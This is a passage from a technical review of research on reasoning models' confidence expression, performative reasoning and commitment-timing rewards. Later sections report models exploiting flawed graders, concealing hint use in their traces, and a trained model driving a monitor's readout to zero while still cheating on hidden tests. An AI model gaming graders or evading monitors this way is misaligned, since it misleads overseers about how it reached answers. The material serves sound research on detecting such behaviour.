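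*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that a model gives several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of diagnostic cases, three answers from this model included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model. However, its first answer was correct less often, in 43% of cases compared with 55%. A doctor would learn from such a list which alternatives deserve a test. But the percentages only estimate how likely each diagnosis is to be correct, so a model that had settled on tuberculosis at the first symptom could give the same list.

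Suppose a prompt includes an expert's suggestion, and such suggestions are right 80% of the time. A model that copies the suggestion at step 1 and states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so it loses no reward if it then writes eleven more steps of apparent deliberation without mentioning the expert.

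## Matching stated confidence to the model's internal state

Damani and colleagues' RLCR method scores stated confidence only against the answer key. Other researchers use the model's internal state as the target, an approach they call faithful calibration. At each step, the wording should be as confident as the model's internals indicate, whether or not the answer is right. This is closer to what an announcement should achieve, because a model that keeps hedging after it has committed would score badly.

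### Scoring one sentence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step $s$ of a trace with

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

Here $D$ is the decisiveness of the wording, from 0 to 1, and $C$ is an estimate of the model's internal confidence at that step. A language model rates $D$ using examples that reflect how people understand hedges. One example, which says a man was "probably born" in a certain town, is rated 0.689. "The answer is 100" is rated 1.

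Suppose the model in the coat example has committed to £75 and writes at step 8, "It's probably £75." The probe's reading of 98% can serve as $C$. The sentence has a $D$ of 0.69, so it scores 1 − |0.69 − 0.98| = 0.71, while "The coat costs £75," with a $D$ of 1, would score 0.98. The hedge is misleading at step 8, but it would have been accurate at step 3, when the probe read 70%. At that step, the hedged sentence would have scored 0.99 and the flat statement 0.70.

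The score doesn't depend on the correct price. If a model had wrongly committed to £80 and the reading was 98%, it would score 0.98 for "The coat costs £80", whereas RLCR would penalise it heavily for stating such confidence.

The score also doesn't depend on which answer the model has chosen. "A quarter of 80 is 20" is fully decisive, so it would also score 0.98 after commitment. A model trained on $F$ alone could therefore fill the remaining steps with unhedged arithmetic and never announce its choice. A developer who wanted announcements would need a separate check that the step states the answer.

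Another difficulty is that $D$ gives each hedge the meaning people give it, and models may use hedges differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models each used hedges consistently, even if not as people do. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how often other sampled responses contradicted it, then averaged this confidence over the sentences containing each hedge. For GPT-5, this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with a mean error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other datasets.

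Most models seemed to rank hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An overseer therefore can't assume that "probably" reflects the same internal confidence in a maths trace as in a legal one.

### Doubt in the wording only

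Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five datasets, covering competition maths, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, legal reasoning and puzzles in story form. They estimated $C$ in three ways:

- RCC combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using the model's hidden states to judge which tokens relate to the previous step. It then mixes the result with the confidence carried over from earlier steps.
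- DeepConf measures how strongly the model's next-token predictions favour one candidate over the others.
- Sampling consistency regenerates the text from the start of the step ten times and counts how many versions agree with the original step.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 0.73 with RCC, 0.76 with DeepConf and 0.67 with sampling consistency, averaged over the datasets. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model whose confidence ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1 would score 0.875 if its wording always had a decisiveness of 0.75, even though a reader would learn nothing about its confidence from that wording. Correlations are more informative because they measure whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Across traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

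To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results on graduate-level questions, with RCC as the estimate of confidence.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithful calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
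| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions' outputs were about nine or ten times as long and often contained hesitation, self-questioning and corrections, but the models' internal confidence did not fall to match. The two models were trained to imitate another model's traces, so they may have learned to express doubt as a matter of style. That resembles performative reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models had already committed to an answer, because $C$ here measures confidence in the current step, not in the final answer.

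Prompting did not improve the reasoning models' faithful calibration on average. One prompt told the models that they had precise awareness of their internal uncertainty and gave them a list of hedges matched to confidence levels. Similar prompts had improved faithful calibration in ordinary chat models, but in the reasoning models the average change was about zero with all three estimators, even though accuracy often improved. On competition maths, for example, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 63% to 77%, while its faithful calibration under RCC went from 0.79 to 0.78. Developers probably can't rely on prompting alone to make reasoning models disclose their internal state.

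### Choosing an estimator to reward

A reward for faithful calibration needs a value for $C$, and the estimators can give different values for the same text. In one trace, QwQ-32B considered whether a sentence from a court ruling overruled an earlier decision. It wrote that it was uncertain, changed direction and then answered correctly. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.57.

| Estimator | Internal confidence | Average step score |
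|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| RCC | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.88 | 0.62 |

A reward based on DeepConf would leave this trace almost unchanged, while one based on sampling consistency would push the model to write much more boldly. Across all traces, internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% when measured by RCC but in 46% when measured by sampling consistency. In at least roughly a fifth of traces, then, a reward based on RCC would favor bolder wording and one based on sampling consistency would not.

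Each estimator also responds to things other than confidence in the answer. Sampling consistency depends on how repeatable the next step is. In a puzzle about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B reached the wrong answer in three steps and got a confidence score of 1.00. The distilled DeepSeek model reached the right answer in 147 steps and got 0.54, plausibly because a long exploration can continue in many ways. A model that had settled on its answer but could check it in several ways might score low for the same reason. The reward would then encourage the model to hedge after it had committed to an answer, which is the habit the developer wants to remove. Stock phrases such as "let me double-check" can skew DeepConf because they are easy to predict however confident the model is in its answer.

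A model can also raise $F$ by changing $C$ instead of its wording. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with the distilled DeepSeek model, which has the same base. On the expert questions, faithful calibration under DeepConf was 0.79 for the distilled model and 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. The distilled model's wording was more decisive and its token-level confidence was lower, and both differences narrowed the gap between wording and confidence. Nobody had trained it to improve this score, but a reward could encourage the same shift.

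Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used a single estimator as a reward. Their models attached a confidence number to each sentence of an answer. The reward compared these numbers with the consistency of sampled responses, and also had terms for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format. With standard reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's faithful calibration rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on the trivia dataset used for training, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a hallucination benchmark. Its average over ten datasets fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 0.60 to 0.77.

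Their own method adds a self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its confidence numbers will match the estimator, and the accuracy of this prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

where $F_{\text{gold}}$ is the true share. If a rollout has above-average faithfulness, training multiplies that part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. This raised the average to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for Llama. Some of the gain may come simply from giving faithfulness more weight, since a model that predicts 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 still gets a factor of 1.84, against 2 for a perfect prediction.

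Liu and colleagues used sampling consistency in both the reward and the test. The models clearly learned to predict it, even on datasets they had not trained on. But sampling consistency had little in common with the other measures in reasoning traces, so the result doesn't establish that their stated confidence matches their internal state more broadly. As with announcements, a developer would need a test that the reward didn't use, in this case a second estimator.

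### Learning to report without starting to disclose

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, trained reasoning models to predict their confidence in the answer partway through a trace. Their target is closer to commitment than the step-level estimates above, because it comes from forced answers. The method, ConfSFT, works as follows:

1. The model solves competition maths problems in its usual way.
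2. The researchers cut each trace just before the word "Wait". If the word occurs more than 32 times, they keep 32 cuts spread over the trace.
3. At each cut, they force a trial answer.
4. They calculate the model's confidence in that answer from its token probabilities and round it up to the next multiple of 2%.
5. They take the trace up to the cut, add a sentence that begins "my confidence in the answer so far is" after a short explanation of the scale, and train the model to complete it with the calculated number.

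If the trial answer has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the confidence is their geometric mean:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

For a trial answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the model learns to write "60%" at that point. The calculation needs no answer key, and a wrong trial answer can have high confidence.

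Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next tokens. ConfSFT computes the loss only on the tokens of the number, "60%". The model isn't directly trained to reproduce the trace, reason more briefly or begin the sentence about confidence. After each round, the researchers collect new traces from the updated model on fresh problems and repeat the process.

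The models became better at predicting their confidence on problems held out from training. They also used a wide range of numbers instead of concentrating on a few. Their traces became shorter, although nothing in the loss favoured brevity. Averaged over five maths, science and coding benchmarks, token use fell by 10.3% for Gemma 4 E2B, 11.1% for both Nemotron Nano 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, and 19.2% for Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy did not change significantly.

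Fine-tuning on partial traces might have shortened the reasoning regardless of the confidence targets used. To check this, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the targets with others, including the same values randomly shuffled among the points where the traces were cut.

| Number the model learned to predict | Change in tokens, Gemma | Change in tokens, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence at the cut | −11.7% | −9.7% |
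| How far through the trace the cut was | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| 100% if the trial answer was right, 2% if wrong | +5.9% | −2.9% |
| Shuffled confidence | −0.1% | +4.0% |

Shuffling removed the saving, so the saving evidently depended on matching each number to the right point in the trace. The evidence is cleaner for Gemma than for Nemotron, because Nemotron's shuffled version came from the second round of training while the others came from the fourth. But on Gemma, learning the position alone gave more than half of the saving.

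The shorter traces may contain less performative reasoning. Before training, Nemotron wrote a median of another 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 95%, and continuing past that point seldom improved the answer. But the proportions of planning, exploring and checking stayed much the same after training, so there is no sign that the model mainly cut its late checking.

For an overseer, the most important result is that the models never began stating their confidence in their traces unprompted, though they could report it when a tester supplied the opening of the sentence. ConfSFT masked the loss on those opening words, so training made an answer such as "60%" more likely after them without making the models more likely to write them. The lack of unprompted reports is therefore no evidence that the models were hiding anything.

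A developer could try to teach the habit by including the whole sentence in the loss at some of the cuts, so that the reward for announcements has something to reinforce. The developer could instead insert the opening words at regular intervals while the model reasons and let it fill in the number. This wouldn't depend on any habit, but the model would also have to state its current answer, since "98%" alone doesn't tell the reader which bid or price it refers to. The interruptions could also change the reasoning. *Don't Ask*, a 2026 paper on numeric self-reports, describes evidence that requesting confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely affects the answers of instruction-tuned models, but repeated requests in the middle of a long trace could have a larger effect.

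### Using confidence and having access to it

A model might predict its confidence by drawing on an internal signal or by reading its own trace as an outsider would. The first explanation is plausible only if the model has an internal signal that affects its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal by letting models decline to answer.

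Researchers first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The confidence recorded in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty or any other factor they tested.

They tested for causation in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, which gave a direction associated with confidence. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Shifting the activations toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and shifting them toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

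Part of this effect may come from how Kumaran and colleagues derived the direction. They sorted the questions by the difference between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining, so the resulting direction could represent the choice to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The GPT-4o experiment avoids this problem because the model could not abstain when they measured its confidence, but that experiment shows only a correlation.

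They also asked each model to rate its confidence in words after seeing its own answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the token probabilities, yet each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known, so stated confidence carried information about the model's behaviour that the token probabilities did not. This also complicates the idea that $C$ has a single correct value.

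These experiments do not show whether a model can report the signal it uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson showing that people can fail at this too, in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. The models in the abstention experiments also answered without written reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about whether a reasoning model could tell at which step it had decided.

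Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own state that isn't available to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. It also describes a model that seemed to have such access but probably did not. After writing a sentence, the model could identify its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later work found that anyone could do the same from the sentence alone.

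*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem when models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In another kind of test, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input. The survey finds the overall evidence mixed, since some models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did appear to use information that an observer lacked.

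*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and would change if the state changed. The model must also recognize the state internally before putting it into words, rather than infer it by reading its own output. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same definition. Its experiments alter hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and examine only the first token of the response, before the model has any of its own response to read.

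Hosseini and colleagues show that the reports became more accurate, but an outside model might predict the same numbers from the same traces. A tester could train one to find out. If it did equally well, an overseer could use it as a monitor without training the reasoning model to report. The comparison should include traces in which the model keeps hedging after it has committed, because a model that judges its own state from such text would be misled just as any other reader would be.

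## Rewards on when the decision is made

The rewards discussed so far depend on something the model states, such as an announcement or a confidence number. A developer can instead reward the timing of the decision without asking for a statement. Some researchers have trained models to stop writing once they have an answer, while others have trained models to decide later.

Either change would shrink the disclosure gap, but the model still wouldn't write that it has decided. An overseer would have to trust that the training had worked and treat the end of the trace as the moment of decision.

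### Scoring steps as well as answers

Rewards on timing extend an older idea, the process reward. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts outcome reward models, which score final answers, with process reward models, which score the reasoning step by step. A step's score usually reflects whether the step is correct.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that feedback on outcomes was enough, and took fewer labels, when only the final answer mattered. Feedback on steps helped when the working also had to be right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on the same maths solutions and found that those trained with feedback on steps did better at every amount of data. But models can learn to exploit reward models that score steps. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues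 trained small models on competition maths with only step scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

A reward for correct steps also doesn't measure when the model decided. In the coat example, a model that had settled on £75 could recalculate a quarter of £60 several times, and every repetition would be correct. *Drop the Act* therefore treats rewards for correct steps and rewards on commitment as complementary.

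### Ending the trace at the decision

To remove text written after the decision, *Drop the Act* introduced ProFIL, short for probe-filtered reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. The researchers take traces from the model before this training and force an answer after every step. The first step with a correct forced answer is the commitment point.
2. They label every later step as performative and every earlier step as not.
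3. They train a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations, and then freeze it.
4. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight rollouts per question. A frozen copy of the original model reads each rollout, and the probe uses the copy's activations to give every step a probability of being performative.
5. If the average probability for a rollout reaches a threshold, the algorithm sets both the reward and the advantage of that rollout to zero.

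With $\bar p_i$ for the average probability of rollout $i$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the filtered reward and advantage are

$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } \bar p_i < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)} & \text{if } \bar p_i < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The frozen copy matters because a model might otherwise learn to change the activations the probe reads while writing the same text. With the frozen copy, the model can lower its score only by writing something different.

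The table applies the filter to the four invented rollouts used earlier to explain GRPO, with a threshold of 0.5 and invented probe readings.

| Rollout | Course of the trace | Probe average | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works its way to the right answer at step 11 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Settles on the right answer at step 3, deliberates until step 12 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0 |
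| 3 | Settles on the right answer at step 3, says so, then checks it | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | Works its way to a wrong answer | 0.1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

ProFIL ignores rollout 2 rather than lowering its probability, so such traces become rarer only because training strengthens traces like rollout 1. Rollout 3 also gets zero, although the model disclosed its decision. The labels depend only on whether a correct answer was already available, so they count an honest announcement, and any checking after it, as performative. A developer who combined ProFIL with a reward for announcements would reward and filter out the same sentence unless the labels made an exception for it.

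The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On three of the four test sets, the main result is the share of traces that the frozen probe flags as performative. Converted into counts, the results are:

| Test set | Traces | Flagged after ordinary GRPO | Flagged after ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 131 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 500 | 3 | 0 |
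| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 500 | 8 | 4 |

*Drop the Act* reports reductions of 11–100%, but the 100% reduction is based on three traces in GSM8K, and a 50% reduction is based on four traces in MMLU-Redux. Both baselines are so close to zero that neither result is much evidence of an effect. On the fourth test set, which has 68 tool-use tasks, the average share of performative blocks in a trace fell only from 0.527 to 0.468, and the confidence intervals overlap.

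The evidence for ProFIL therefore comes mostly from LiveCodeBench, where performativity fell from 0.267 to 0.076. A control run on the same problems penalized every character, subtracting about 0.3 from the reward for a 12,000-character trace. It produced the shortest traces of the three runs, but performativity rose to 0.374. The interval around that figure overlaps with the baseline's, so the length penalty may not have increased performativity, but it clearly didn't reduce it. In one example, chosen for its strong contrast, the model with the length penalty wrote half as much as the baseline but still derived the solution repeatedly and introduced a bug.

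ProFIL's effect on accuracy is unclear. During training, its best score on sampled answers was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for ordinary GRPO. At the final checkpoint, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, accuracy was 0.183 for ProFIL, 0.214 for ordinary GRPO and 0.229 for the length penalty. These are 24, 28 and 30 problems out of 131, so chance could explain the differences. Each condition also had only one training run, which could mislead because Mendi and Bent's results varied widely between runs with the same reward.

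Another result raises doubts about the probe. Of the most performative third of baseline LiveCodeBench traces, only about 33% ended in a correct program. By definition, a step is performative only if the model could already have given a correct program, so most of these traces should have succeeded. Either the model often lost a working program, or the probe flagged many steps that came before any commitment.

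Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, edit rollouts instead of filtering them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and found that its successful rollouts repeated their answer more often than its failed rollouts for the same question. Ordinary GRPO can therefore reinforce the repetition along with the solution.

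Their method finds the first sentence after which a program can extract a correct answer from the text so far. From there it looks for a safe place to stop, removes the rest of the reasoning and has the model write up its answer. The edited copy joins the group with a score of 1, while an unedited correct rollout scores 0 and a wrong one −1. If every rollout for a question is right and has an edited copy, the originals get an advantage of −1 and the copies +1, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every original zero. The algorithm excludes the shared opening from the original's update, so the negative advantage applies only to the text after the cut.

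Wei and colleagues report shorter traces with no loss of performance in maths, science and coding. But the method acts only after the answer appears in the text, so it doesn't narrow the disclosure gap. In the coat trace, £75 first appears in the last step, so there would be nothing to remove, even though the model had settled on that price three steps earlier.

Text after an early answer can still be useful. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares, at each point in a trace, the model's chance of being right if stopped there with its chance if it continues. Stopping helps only when the immediate answer is more likely to be right. If a model would be right 70% of the time when stopped and 90% when left to finish, stopping lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

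ProFIL and rollout editing both use an answer key to find where a training trace could have stopped. The finished model has no key, so it may also stop after a wrong first answer that further reasoning would have corrected.

### Making the decision come later

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) see early commitment as a sign of poor reasoning and try to delay it. They first tested whether it accompanies mistakes in the trace. They forced two 32-billion-parameter models to answer at eleven points in each trace and measured how often these answers matched the model's final one. They called a trace prematurely confident if this agreement did not clearly rise from start to end. A separate model then counted logical flaws in the traces.

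| Benchmark | Flaws per prematurely confident trace | Flaws per other trace |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (multi-step puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The association is strong on the common-sense questions and weak on the last two benchmarks. The flaw counts also depend on a judge model, which can be wrong. In one question, a man thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the reasoning model has to pick an idea he might not like. It wrote in its trace that he would probably favour a "control model" and then picked "manual". The judge marked this as a contradiction, but rejecting an idea he would like seems consistent with the question.

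Their training method, progressive confidence shaping, forces ten answers at each of six points in every rollout, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. If $c_k$ is the share of correct answers at point $k$, the penalty is

$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = [0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. The algorithm subtracts $P$ from the rollout's GRPO advantage. Correct answers early in the trace therefore count against a rollout, and correct answers late in the trace count in its favour. For a model that is already 90% sure to give the right answer before it starts reasoning, the sum might be

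$$0.45 + 0.27 + 0.09 - 0.095 - 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.085$$

The table compares this with other invented trajectories.

| Course of the trace | Share of correct forced answers at the six points | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Decides early | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1 | −0.085 |
| Builds up gradually | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | −0.68 |
| Decides suddenly around the middle | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| Decides only at the very end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 |
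| Abandons an early right answer | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.68 |
| Sticks to a wrong answer throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With $\eta = 1$, the gradual trace gains about 0.6 more than the early one, roughly the advantage of a right answer in the four-rollout example. A sudden decision around the middle gains even more. So despite the method's name, the penalty rewards deciding at a particular time rather than deciding gradually. A model could also get the benefit by keeping its forced answers unstable until halfway. A reward for a smaller disclosure gap has the same weakness.

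On easy questions where every rollout is right, the penalty would be the only training signal, and it would push the model to take longer over questions it can already answer. Gai and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their maths experiments by keeping only hard problems.

The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 936 with 467 + 524 − 55. On a hard version with four numbers, Qwen2.5-3B solved 19.1% of puzzles after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after progressive confidence shaping. The share of traces with a logical flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

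Some of this gain came from partial credit, since a rollout that ends in a wrong answer can still get credit if some of its forced answers were right. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to rollouts with right final answers, accuracy still rose by 24.0 points. The baseline was also unusually weak. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only 24.0% of the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, so the method may have partly rescued a run that had stopped exploring. On an easier version of the puzzles, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

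The average weighted sum on the hard puzzles was −0.018 with ordinary GRPO and −0.298 with the new method. Wrong answers probably add little to this average, so higher accuracy alone would lower it. Dividing by accuracy gives roughly −0.09 per right answer with ordinary GRPO and −0.49 with the new method. The model trained with the new method therefore seems to have reached its right answers later in the trace than the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

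Ordinary training can make early decisions more common even when reasoning would help. Before training, a model rarely writes reasoning that builds toward the right answer on hard puzzles, so an outcome reward has little to reinforce. On easier puzzles, some training checkpoints skipped the reasoning and wrote only the equation. When the researchers asked one of these models to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and its traces contained 169 flaws. A model that had kept reasoning solved 98, with two flaws in its traces. Asking for a trace after a model has stopped reasoning may therefore produce text that has little to do with the answer.

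Gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy on science questions rose by 3–6 points for three Qwen3 models. On AIME, a competition maths exam, the share of problems a small model solved within 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or from 11 problems to 13.

The test more relevant to an overseer added misleading hints to maths questions. On AIME questions, a model with 7 billion parameters acknowledged the hint in 15.2% of its traces after ordinary GRPO and 22.2% after progressive confidence shaping. On a harder version of school maths, the rate rose from 5.4% to 8.2%. Gai and colleagues explain that a model which has not yet decided works through the evidence openly, including the hint, whereas one that has decided uses the hint without mentioning it.

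This is some evidence that a reward on timing can increase disclosure without directly rewarding it. But nearly four in five of the AIME traces contained no acknowledgement of the hint. The detector looked for patterns in the text, so the figures do not show how often the hint had changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues reached far higher rates by training models directly to admit a cue's influence, though they used different questions and counted only answers that the cue had influenced.

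### Early commitment to a wrong answer

ProFIL and progressive confidence shaping both train on agreement with the correct answer, so they do not detect when a model firmly commits to a wrong one. The model would lose the reward for correctness, but nothing would discourage the early decision itself. The car-park recommendation has no correct answer, so a developer could not calculate either measure for it.

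Gai and colleagues compared forced answers with the model's own final answer when they studied existing traces, but with the correct answer for training. This let them score the forced answers with the existing answer checker, whereas comparing two freely written answers needs extra rules for each task. It also let them give partial credit. These reasons make sense if the aim is accuracy, but an overseer also wants to catch decisions that came from a shortcut, which may lead to a right or wrong answer.

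Research on detecting shortcuts shows how much the choice matters. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed TRACE in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. They trained models on maths problems with a deliberate flaw. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit these flaws while writing traces that looked like ordinary working.

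TRACE cuts each trace at several points, makes the model answer at each one, and records the average reward the flawed grader gives those answers. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of the trace completed. A model that can earn the full reward after 10% of its trace scores about 0.9, and one that needs 90% scores about 0.1. The test flags a trace if its score is above the model's average score before training.

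When the answer was hidden in the ID number, TRACE detected shortcuts in maths with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, close to a perfect 1. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the traces levelled off near 0.7. For coding problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. Wang and colleagues caution that a habit of writing too much raises the TRACE score even without a shortcut, so testers may need to compare it with results on clean questions.

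Shen and colleagues' measure, which doesn't need the reward, also detected shortcuts. For 43 of their 50 maths problems, the hinted trace reached the commitment threshold earlier than the unhinted one. The AUC for telling hinted from unhinted traces was 0.878 overall and 0.931 on the 40 pairs where both answers were right, so the measure wasn't simply detecting mistakes.

The signal is weaker for individual traces. Easy problems could produce early commitment with or without the hint, and when the model failed to use the hint, its trace often looked like honest work. Shen and colleagues recommend using the measure to choose traces for closer inspection, not as proof of cheating. A measure of temporary moves away from the final answer did no better than chance, although they had expected honest reasoning to show such reversals.

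Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, compared several ways of measuring early commitment within a framework they call ConfLens. They trained one of their models with a grader that accepted either the correct answer or any number divisible by 5. The table gives the AUC for detecting shortcuts in maths with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Measure at each step | Correct answer hidden in the prompt | Grader also accepts multiples of 5 |
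|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight forced answers | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.406 | 0.475 |

The measure based on the correct answer worked very well when the shortcut led to that answer. When the shortcut led to a wrong answer, the measure ranked an honest trace as more suspicious than a shortcut trace nine times out of ten. A training penalty based on it could therefore mainly punish honest traces. Agreement among forced answers worked in both settings because it does not depend on which answer the model has chosen.

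Asking the model for its confidence at each step did worse than guessing in both settings shown. The models often reported lower confidence when they were taking a shortcut, even though their forced answers had already settled. These models had not been trained to state their confidence, but the result suggests that developers should test such reports on shortcut traces in particular.

To avoid sampling eight answers at every step, Zhang and colleagues also measured how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were just after the marker that opens the answer. This took about 0.35 seconds per maths question, compared with 3.8 for TRACE, and had broadly similar accuracy.

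They then used the detector to help reward models, which often gave high marks to fluent shortcut traces. When the detector flagged a response, they attached a warning that the response probably did not match how the model had decided. The reward models then accepted a higher proportion of faithful responses. A plain warning worked better than one with a numerical probability. In effect, the researchers supplied the disclosure that the model had left out, and this was useful to a reader even though the model had learned nothing new.

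### Penalising early commitment in training

If shortcuts make a model commit early, a developer might penalise early commitment during training. Wang and colleagues predicted that doing this with TRACE would backfire because the model would learn to cheat while keeping its score low, but they did not test this. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested a similar approach using Shen and colleagues' measure.

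The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short Python programs. The prompt showed one test, and the reward depended on passing it. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer to that test. They hid two more tests per problem and counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

One version of the penalty forced four answers at each of five points, between 10% and 90% of the trace, and averaged their agreement with the program the model eventually wrote. Another used only the point at 25%. If $\psi_i$ is the resulting score for rollout $i$ in a group of eight, its reward was

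$$R_i = R_i^{\text{env}} - \max\!\left(\frac{\psi_i - \mathrm{mean}(\psi)}{\mathrm{std}(\psi)},\ 0\right)$$

where $R_i^{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward. Before training, the researchers had checked that both scores distinguished cheating from honest programs moderately well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

Each version had three runs, which differed only in their random seed.

| Points measured | Seed | Median trained score | Cheating programs | Programs that passed every test |
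|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

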